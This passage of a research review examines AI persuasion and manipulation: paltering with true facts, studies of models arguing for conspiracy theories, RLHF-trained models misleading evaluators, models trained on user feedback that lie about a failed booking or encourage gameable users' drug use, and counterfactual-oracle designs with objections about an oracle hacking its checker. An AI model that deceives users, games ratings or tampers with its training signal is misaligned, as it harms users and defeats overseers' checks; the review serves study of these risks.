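That limit disappears if the judge is wrong about the test. Suppose she assumes that it flags only one innocent person in ten. She would then expect 30 guilty and 7 innocent people among those flagged, so a flag makes her 81% sure of guilt. The prosecutor can order a test that flags everybody and truthfully report each time that it flagged the defendant. She convicts all 100, including the 70 who are innocent.

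If somebody later learns who was guilty, they can now tell that she was overconfident, because she was 81% sure each time and right 30% of the time. The same check would show no error in the original example, where half of the people she thought 50% likely to be guilty were guilty. So concealing the design gives the prosecutor more power, but it also leaves evidence that the open version doesn't.

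An oracle's users are usually in the position of the judge who doesn't know, because they see the facts in an answer but not how the system selected them. For example, suppose ten facts bear on a choice between two jobs, five favoring each, and each fact on its own should double the odds that the job it favors is better. A user who knew all ten would be undecided. An oracle that recommends the first job gives three of the facts in its favor. If the user takes them for a fair sample, the odds rise from even to 8 to 1, and the user becomes about 89% confident that the first job is better. A user who knows that the oracle would have given three favorable facts about whichever job it recommended should hardly change their mind.

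Users could protect themselves by assuming the worst about every selection of facts, but then they would also ignore the decisive fact about commuting in answer (a). Distrust helps only if they apply it to the manipulative answers, and for that they would need to know how the oracle chooses which facts to include.

The court example would be hard to turn into a practical test for oracles. In the forum discussion *bayesian persuasion*, an economist suggested applying the model to persuasive AI, and one participant pointed out that the model needs a list of the possible states of the world. A court has two, guilty and innocent. One can draw up a list for some narrow questions, such as how far a share price will move next week, but the participant expected this to be practically impossible in most cases. The example proves that true information can steer decisions, but it gives no measure of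 how often this happens.

### How much of AI persuasion is facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasive strategies. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no such conversation.

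Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Two well-known persuasion techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long, sympathetic conversations. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

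The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the conditions tested, and 75% among models that had received a developer's own full training.

An AI fact-checker rated 81% of these claims as more accurate than not, and its scores agreed closely with those of professionals on a sample. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it had other instructions.

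One of the training methods resembles training an oracle on judgments people make after reading. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, another model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor selected the one with the largest predicted change. With two open models, this method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, although the selection rule did not take truth into account.

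The evidence suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. And among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones didn't persuade people more. They conclude that the inaccuracy was probably a by-product of producing so many claims. If so, an oracle that learned to replace its false claims with true ones would lose little of its influence.

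Experiments with expert human persuaders are consistent with this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that limiting how much the AI could contribute reduced its persuasiveness to human levels, and that the number of checkable claims also predicted which humans were most persuasive.

None of this explains why more claims are more persuasive. People may be responding sensibly to more reasons. They may also be giving in to more claims than anyone could check in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Counting claims can't distinguish the first response, which is learning, from the second, which is close to the fatigue that makes readers click "helpful".

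### Facts against conspiracy theories, and for them

Some of the best-known research on AI persuasion made the AI's reliance on facts look reassuring. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether people cling to conspiracy theories because they haven't seen good enough evidence against their own reasons for believing them. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to those reasons. Others talked with the AI about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and the rest as misleading, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

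In 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released that September include 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and the effect is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

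Later studies varied the set-up. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted in most versions. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 people and found that the effect also occurs when people think they are talking to a human, so it doesn't depend on deference to a machine.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers theories that were days old. The researchers recruited 472 people after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and 1,042 after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with the AI reduced belief more than an unrelated chat or a fact sheet did. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes the fact sheet as 15 items with citations. Plain facts were therefore less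 effective than facts the AI picked in response to what each person said.

The AI in these studies picked its facts to change people's minds, as the prosecutor picked his test. Many people would still call this education, and part of the reason must be that the AI's conclusions were correct. To find out whether the method itself favors true conclusions, researchers had to use it to argue for false ones.

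Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for it or against it, as chance decided. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and belief was measured on a 100-point scale:

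| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Average rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Average fall when it argued against | False claims when arguing for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard, allowed to invent evidence | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate and truthful arguments | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

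When the AI was free to lie, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. But arguments against a theory were more likely to change someone's mind by a very large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard them moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for a theory.

The instruction to be truthful cut the AI's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the theory as instructed. In many of these, it started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. This is good evidence that developers should require truthfulness, even if truthfulness alone isn't enough.

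Belief still rose by 4.6 points, and by about 5 points even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead. The AI could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that they seemed to imply a false one.

The experiment is an imperfect test of an entirely truthful AI. About 6% of the claims supporting the theories were still false, an AI did the fact-checking, and the researchers hadn't preregistered this experiment separately. The court example covers the entirely truthful case in principle, since the prosecutor says nothing false.

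In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked with four newer models that had permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. The other three models raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Claude Opus 4.6 raised it the most, although only 41% of its claims were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models differ in many other ways, but this result is another sign that persuasion doesn't depend on the number of lies.

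Paltering may also be harder to undo. After the AI had promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief to almost 6 points below its original level. When every claim was true, there is nothing to rebut, so a correction would have to supply what the AI left out. That requires knowing what a fair account would have included.

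### What an informative answer has to do

If truthfulness doesn't rule out manipulation, perhaps being informative does. That depends on how one measures it.

The number of facts in an answer is a poor measure of manipulation, because models used facts to argue for whichever side they were given. The reader's own impression is no better. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated the AI that promoted theories higher for telling them things they hadn't heard before (6.2 versus 5.1 out of 10), which invented evidence is bound to do, and they considered its arguments stronger. The second experiment gave similar results. An analysis pooling all four experiments is worded as favoring the AI that argued against the theories, but this conflicts with the paper's abstract and discussion.

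A stricter measure is whether the user's beliefs become more accurate. By that measure, most of the paltering would count as manipulation, but the prosecutor's test would not, because it reduces the error in the judge's beliefs.

The most promising measure is whether the answer helps people make better decisions by their own standards. The prosecutor's test fails this measure, because the judge gets 70 verdicts right with or without it. But an oracle could pass by giving answers slightly more useful than no answer, while still steering its users. If the prosecutor's test flagged 29 innocent people instead of 30, the judge would get 71 verdicts right and he would still get 59 convictions. The problem only becomes clear when his test is compared with the perfect one he could have ordered, which would have given her 100 correct verdicts. An oracle can't tell users everything, so someone has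 to decide which other true answer it could have given is the fair comparison.

As in David's slot machine example, the result also depends on the user's aims. If the judge thought that convicting an innocent person was ten times worse than freeing a guilty one, she would need to be about 91% sure before convicting. A flag from the prosecutor's original test would still make her only 50% sure, so she would acquit all 100 defendants, and the test would not change her verdicts.

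## What experiments show about judgments formed after reading

Developers who train an oracle on its users' ratings rely on people to judge an answer well after reading it. Researchers can't tell from ratings alone whether people do this, so they have to compare the ratings with something else, such as an answer key or the user's later regret.

### Approval without accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on tasks with known right answers. Because asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, the training used an automatic score that imitates human verdicts. Wen and colleagues wanted to know how training to raise that score affected the correctness of answers and, separately, the verdicts of people with limited time to judge them.

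In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote short programs. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

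| Task and source of the training score | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

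Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The evaluators in the first row had only two answers to choose from, and after the training they were wrong more often than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence, and it argued consistently for a wrong answer where the original model often contradicted itself. The programs became harder to read while still passing the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

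Wen and colleagues study what they call "U-sophistry", in which a model misleads its evaluators even though its developers didn't intend it to. They don't define manipulation, and they don't need a theory of good reasoning because they use an answer key to determine when U-sophistry has happened.

The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to 482, so the model usually lacked the information to answer. The automatic judge never saw the passage. The model could do no better than guess and make the guess sound good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with the full text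 and a newer model, accuracy rose along with the training score. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Wen's side replied that cutting long texts is common practice, and that they had withheld the passage from the judge to imitate people who have no time to read it.

The human results still hold despite this criticism. People with the passage in front of them accepted more wrong answers, so approval after reading can rise while accuracy stays flat. The criticism does weaken the claim that standard training produces such answers by default. In the faulty set-up, the model learned to convince a judge who couldn't check its answers, and many users can't check the answers they get about medicine or law either.

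### Users who reward the wrong thing

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They call a user "gameable" if a model can get a good rating from them through harmful influence, so training on such users' ratings can reward harm.

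In one scenario, a user asks for help with a booking and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users tell a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use, and some of them, called gameable users, reward the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

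A developer who looked at average behaviour would have missed this. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

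The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, and the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This makes a test of intent harder to apply, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

No real person took part, and Williams and colleagues deliberately made some of the simulated users gameable, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how common such people are. It does show that a fairly simple training method produces a model that finds and exploits them if they exist, and that a model can get a high average rating while seriously harming a few users.

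Evidence from real products is less extreme. The visible results of OpenAI's withdrawn update and Meta's trial with "Love" reactions were flattery and a bubbly tone. Developers also rarely train directly on clicks. They more often use a preference model, which learns to predict which of several responses people would prefer and can include other goals such as honesty.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested a preference model at Anthropic that was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They generated 360 conversations in which a user invites the AI to take over, for example by asking it to confirm a suspicion or decide what they should do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and the preference model picked the response it rated highest from larger and larger sets. If it had favored responses that took over the user's judgment, they would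 have made up a growing share of its picks as the sets grew, but their share hardly changed in either direction.

So this preference model wouldn't have made the problem much worse, but it wouldn't have corrected it either. The test is demanding because an oracle that simply answered a user's request for a moral verdict would fail, while refusing or turning the user back to their own values does not count against the AI.

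### More time to check

Evaluators might do better with more than three minutes and a chance to look things up. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people about 20 minutes to research each question online. Each person answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They stated their confidence in each answer before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after their research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right. Its accuracy was 75%.

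Reading and research helped people in the control group, roughly tripling the odds they gave to the correct answer. But their final accuracy was 74%, about the same as if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4. A second group, which also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, reached 73%.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people's confidence in its answer rose after they read it and rose again after they tried to check it. Many explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI, and they took this as support for its answer. Checking still had some value, because people moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones.

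GPT-4 was not instructed to mislead anyone, and Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to readers' confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The answers don't clearly fit any definition of manipulation. But a developer who waited to collect ratings until users had done their own research would still have received confident approval of mistakes. The experiment had no third group that did the research without seeing the AI's answer, so it can't show how much of this approval came from seeing the answer first.

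### Flattery and the crowd's verdict

Personal advice can't be checked against a set of correct answers, so in their work on affirming chatbots, Cheng and colleagues compared the chatbots' responses with other people's verdicts. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that they had. On average, 11 AI models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

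Their first experiment used invented conflicts of this kind. The flattering response took the user's side, while the other took the crowd's. People who read the flattering response rated it more highly and were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When people discussed their own conflicts, the drop was 10%. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason is that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, so users lacked much of the information they needed to judge the answer.

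In the version published in *Science* (2026), Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. They also found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

Cheng and colleagues study "social sycophancy", in which an AI affirms the user's actions, outlook or self-image. They avoid the word "manipulation". They measure social sycophancy by counting explicit approval of what the user did, which requires no view about the AI's motives or the reader's reasoning but does require some reason to trust the crowd's judgments as a standard. The researchers say that their human responses probably reflect American norms and that they don't mean to define ideal behaviour. The crowd is also a better standard for the invented dilemmas than for people's own conflicts, which no crowd had judged.

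The first two experiments don't show whether the flattering response raised people's opinion of themselves, the other response lowered it, or both. A group that read no response would have helped separate these effects.

### Ratings and regret

One advantage of regret over a crowd's verdict is that it comes from the user. Sharma and colleagues looked for regret in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They define *situational disempowerment* rather than manipulation. People are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. By this definition, an AI can disempower someone by accident, and users can disempower themselves by asking an AI to tell them what to think.

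The researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript doesn't reveal a stranger's values. They had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations, the AI often agreed emphatically with what users already suspected and seldom invented facts. Most of these users came back for more of this agreement.

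A smaller share of conversations contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that the AI had written. Some of these users later wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had apparently acted or made judgments against their own values.

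Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody gave both an early rating and a late one, so the data don't establish that people enjoy such conversations at the time and regret them later. The researchers identified many of the harmful actions because the user had returned to the same conversation to complain, which almost guarantees low ratings for those conversations. Users who regretted a message but never went back to say so still count as satisfied.

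A user who sends a message an AI suggested can discover that it went badly when the recipient stops replying. A false belief produces no such signal, and most people who had adopted one kept believing it. Regret may therefore lead users to correct their ratings when an answer has visible consequences, but not when the answer changed how they interpret those consequences.

People who ask for reassurance may rate chatbots generously whatever reply they get, which would also explain the higher ratings without manipulation. Sharma and colleagues point out that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

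### Counting techniques and measuring effects

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation itself. They define it as influencing people's decisions by deliberately "circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". An AI might do this by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them able to deliberate. Like the philosophers who focus on the reader's reasoning, they treat an attempt at manipulation as harmful even if it fails.

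The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy or on which of two investment funds or two food supplements to choose. Then they either talked with Gemini 3 Pro or turned over cards with written arguments. For some participants, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal using particular manipulative techniques. For others, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

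Akbulut and colleagues measured technique separately from effect. To measure technique, they had a language model look for eight cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model that wrote them was told to use the cues, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

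The experiments measured effect by counting how many people strengthened their opinion, reversed it, or acted on it. In the policy experiments, both versions of the AI did better than the cards on most of these measures, but the version told to manipulate did no better than the other, despite using more than three times as many cues. In the finance experiments, it did better than the other version on only one measure, strengthening opinions that people already leaned towards. In the health experiments, it changed more people's minds than the other version, and the version not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions.

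Individual cues weren't consistently associated with success either. People were less likely to be persuaded when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

Neither measure matches the researchers' own definition of manipulation. The count of techniques includes attempts that changed nobody's mind, and it has no category for choosing true facts one-sidedly. It also depends on how the judge model distinguishes warnings from appeals to fear. The definition includes the word "deliberately", but the count includes cues whether or not they were deliberate. The measure of effect includes people who changed their minds for good reasons, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy".

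The cards don't solve this, since they were also written to support one side. An AI might outperform the cards by manipulating readers, or by answering readers' questions, which a card can't do.

### Hidden incentives, harmful and helpful

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) gave the AI hidden aims that differed morally. They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from rational thinking. They treat whether manipulation is wrong as a separate question, so influence with a well-meant hidden aim can still count as manipulation.

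In one study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States chose an everyday question, such as one about money or loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some versions of the assistant had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on it or getting them to spend more. Others had a matching prosocial incentive, such as encouraging the user to seek support offline or pointing out cheaper options. A control version had no hidden incentive. About half of the assistants also received a profile of the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100.

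| Hidden incentive | Average shift without a profile | Average shift with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | 3.5 | −0.5 |

In the first two rows, a positive number means people moved in the direction of the incentive. Harmful incentives moved people by about ten points, and prosocial ones had no reliable effect. Knowing more about the user made no significant difference.

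The experiments do not show that bad aims make an AI more persuasive. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people already held the prosocial view and had little room to move further towards it, whereas almost nobody starts out wanting to depend on a chatbot. In the conspiracy experiments, where people began unsure, an AI that was free to lie was about equally persuasive when arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. Some of the prosocial assistants also aimed to present several perspectives, and if they succeeded, their users might sensibly have kept their original views.

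Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict how far the person's opinion would shift. The predictions correlated moderately with the actual shifts, at about 0.4 to 0.5. The paper's abstract says that the models systematically underestimated the shifts, but its detailed results are mixed. The actual shift averaged 3.3 points. When the models had no information about the participants, GPT-4o predicted 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.1 3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5 and Llama 3.1 70B 6.1. The existing methods the researchers tried for spotting manipulative language did worse, and none correlated well with how much people changed their minds. These findings and the DeepMind results give reason to doubt that a filter for manipulative phrases would catch the answers that influence people most.

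### The comparison that most studies lack

Most of these experiments measure how much a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions, but not how much a fair and informative answer to the same question would have changed them. Without that comparison, they can't show how much of the AI's influence was justified. If a conversation moves someone's opinion by ten points, a fair answer might have moved it by the same amount, in which case the change was justified. But a fair answer might also have moved it by only two points, or in the opposite direction.

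| Study | What the researchers compared users' judgments with | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | An answer key | Whether the results carry over to questions without one |
| Recchia and colleagues | An answer key, and the same person's earlier confidence | What people would have concluded from research alone |
| Cheng and colleagues | A crowd's verdict, and an answer that did not flatter | What people would have thought after an answer that took no side |
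| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of false belief or regret in the same conversation | How the same users would have rated another reply |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Opinions after reading one-sided cards | What a balanced set of cards would have done |
| Shen and colleagues | Opinions after talking to an assistant without a hidden aim | Whether that assistant informed anyone |

An answer key makes the comparison easy, because everyone should reach the correct answer. A key is most useful for questions where an outsider could have checked the oracle anyway, but people tend to worry about manipulation in cases like the job offers, where a good answer depends partly on what the user wants.

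The control group in the hidden-incentive study comes closer to supplying the comparison, but nobody recorded whether people in it had good reason to change their minds. Although the average shift in that group was small, individual shifts had a standard deviation of 22 points, so many people changed their minds considerably, in both directions.

In DeliberationBench, which Shen and colleagues describe briefly, Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with language models. They compared the resulting changes of opinion with those from deliberative polling, in which ordinary people study balanced material and discuss it before giving their views. The models tended to move opinions in the same direction as deliberation. This is encouraging, but it concerns average opinion on public policy, and an AI could push people in the right direction for bad reasons or push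 them too far.

### An experiment that would supply it

A better experiment would have people judge the same piece of advice after reading different things. Suppose the advice is to take the lower-paid of two jobs, and participants rate it out of 10. Before they read anything else, they record how much they care about salary, travel and so on. The experimenters then assign each of them at random to read one of the following:

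- the bare recommendation;
- the recommendation with a fair summary of all the facts that bear on the choice;
- the recommendation with only the facts the oracle chose, in neutral wording;
- the oracle's full answer, exactly as it wrote it.

Suppose the average ratings are 4, 6, 7 and 9. The oracle's answer raised the rating by 5 points. A fair account would have raised it by 2, the oracle's choice of facts added 1, and its wording added 2. If the oracle's answer had contained a single decisive fact about commuting, plainly stated, all three fuller versions should have produced similar ratings. If it had relied on the compliment about rare talent, most of the increase should have disappeared once the experimenters removed the compliment.

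The fair summary should be about as long as the oracle's answer, because people tend to rate longer answers more highly. Participants should also make a choice with real consequences, such as picking a phone contract and receiving a bonus based on how well it fits the needs they described at the start. The experimenters could then see whether people rate the oracle's answer above the fair summary but make worse choices after reading it. If so, training on ratings would favor the worse answer, and the size of the gap would indicate how strongly.

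The experimenters could give each person several dozen questions, as Recchia and colleagues did, and randomly choose the type of answer to each one. They could then estimate how susceptible each person is to the oracle's answers in general, as well as the group average.

Participants should rate the advice again a month later, after reading the fair summary if they hadn't already seen it. This would give an early and a late judgment from each person, including those who would never have gone back to a chatbot to complain. A large drop among those who had at first read only the oracle's answer would be good evidence that their first rating depended on missing information or on a belief they had since dropped.

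To separate two oracles that wrote the same words for different reasons, the experimenters would also have to vary the oracles' aims.

Someone also has to write the fair summary, which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline. Two people who favor different jobs could write it together, including only what both accept as relevant and accurate. Several pairs could do this independently so that the experimenters could compare the results. If readers rated the advice 5 after reading one pair's summary and 8 after reading another's, there would be no single informed judgment to compare with the oracle's 9.

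## Training an oracle without rewarding it for changing its judge

The experiment with the fair summary could show that an oracle sways its users, but only after training has taught it to do so. Developers could instead design the training so that an oracle never scores higher by changing its judge's mind. They might then not need to define manipulation, just as a university that hides candidates' names from its examiners doesn't need to define favouritism. Proposals of this kind differ mainly in when a person makes the judgment used in training, and whether the oracle's answer can influence that person first.

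### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke predicts something measurable, such as a company's profit. Usually people read its answer, and it earns nothing. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic checker then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If o is the answer and F is the true value, the reward is

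R = I · S(F, o)

Here I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score for reporting the value they really expect. One such rule is −(F − o)². Let p be the probability of an erasure, and let m and v be the mean and variance of F when nobody has read the answer. The expected reward is then

−p · [v + (m − o)²]

Since nobody reads o in these cases, o can't change m or v. The oracle therefore does best by answering m, the outcome to expect if nobody reads the answer. It gets no reward for a message that would persuade a reader to release it, because it gets no reward when someone reads its answer.

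Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. When the network's forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70% of its undisturbed value plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network publishes a forecast of 6, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A published forecast of 10.5 would be correct, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

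An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would learn to forecast 10.5, which would be exactly right, partly because the forecast itself had raised the profit by 4.5. This can be harmful when a question has several self-confirming answers. If depositors believe the oracle's forecast about their bank, either "it will survive" or "it will fail" could come true, and the reward doesn't favour the better outcome. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to choose a forecast for its effects, but its forecasts are wrong whenever readers' reactions affect the outcome.

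The more serious limit is that the design needs a way of checking answers that the answers themselves can't influence. When Armstrong invited the public to submit questions for such oracles, he required each question to come with an automatic way of checking the answer, as a computer can do for a factorisation. Even "Will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful reply only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Because nobody reads a hidden answer, the design can't check whether an explanation is clear or advice is wise, which only a reader can judge.

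Some requests for advice can become forecasts. Someone with two job offers could ask how satisfied they will be in a year with each job, and the checker could record their satisfaction after an erasure. But after an erasure they choose without the oracle's help. If people like them always take the better-paid job, no erasure tests a forecast about the other one. In *Contest*, his 2019 call for questions, Armstrong avoids a similar problem by using a random choice. The people asking want to know which research team to fund. They commit to funding two random teams for a year if the answer is erased, then comparing the teams' performance. The comparison can involve human judgment because the judges have never seen the oracle's answer.

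### Predicting what a person would have said

Paul Christiano relies more on judgments by people who haven't read the answer. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he imagines a system that consults a human about perhaps one decision in 100,000, chosen at random. Otherwise, it predicts what the human would have said and acts on the prediction. Because consultations are rare, the human can spend hours on each one, and a group of people could do the job.

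Whether an answer can affect this judgment depends on what the human sees. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a learner that tries to do what an evaluator would rate highly. The evaluator rates a random sample of cases. If the evaluator reads and rates the oracle's own answers, flattery can raise the ratings, and the oracle can learn to predict that it will. Random sampling keeps the oracle from behaving well on checked cases and badly on the rest, but it doesn't make the evaluator harder to sway.

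Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, describes a version without this weakness in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. A human writes their own answer to the question without seeing the oracle's, and training scores the oracle on how close its answer is to the human's. In the job offer example, a careful adviser might spend a week studying the user's circumstances before writing a recommendation, and the oracle's answer could not influence it.

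At best, an oracle trained this way gives the answer the adviser would have given. It may still do better than an adviser in a hurry, and Christiano suggests testing this by recording real decisions and checking whether the AI or a rushed human better predicts the result of long deliberation. But if the adviser tends to flatter people, the oracle will learn to flatter them too. Christiano accepts this, arguing that with a good enough predictor, the remaining failures are ones that human oversight would also have allowed.

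### Objections to relying on a hidden check

Armstrong and O'Rourke call their designs "both safe and useful", but Dai considers this wrong or misleading. Dai worries that the oracle may foresee a hostile government or AI taking control of its training signal, and give answers that benefit that government or AI. Dai also worries that an imperfect prediction of a human might resemble a person with different values.

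Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that a physical machine computes the score, and the oracle's output can affect that machine. A very capable system might make the checker record a perfect result. Assuming that it can't hack the checker is then much like assuming that it can't escape from a box. Dai replied that storing the answer in memory and measuring its distance from a label seems much less risky than letting a person judge it. Someone else pointed out that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, wouldn't favour hacking the checker. The danger would come from a network that had acquired aims of its own during training, which researchers call a failure of inner alignment.

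Dai came to see that this reply didn't solve the problem, because a network whose goal is for its answer to match the label could also succeed by changing the label. Designers need a network that pursues this goal as if it could not influence the label, even if it can. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could produce it.

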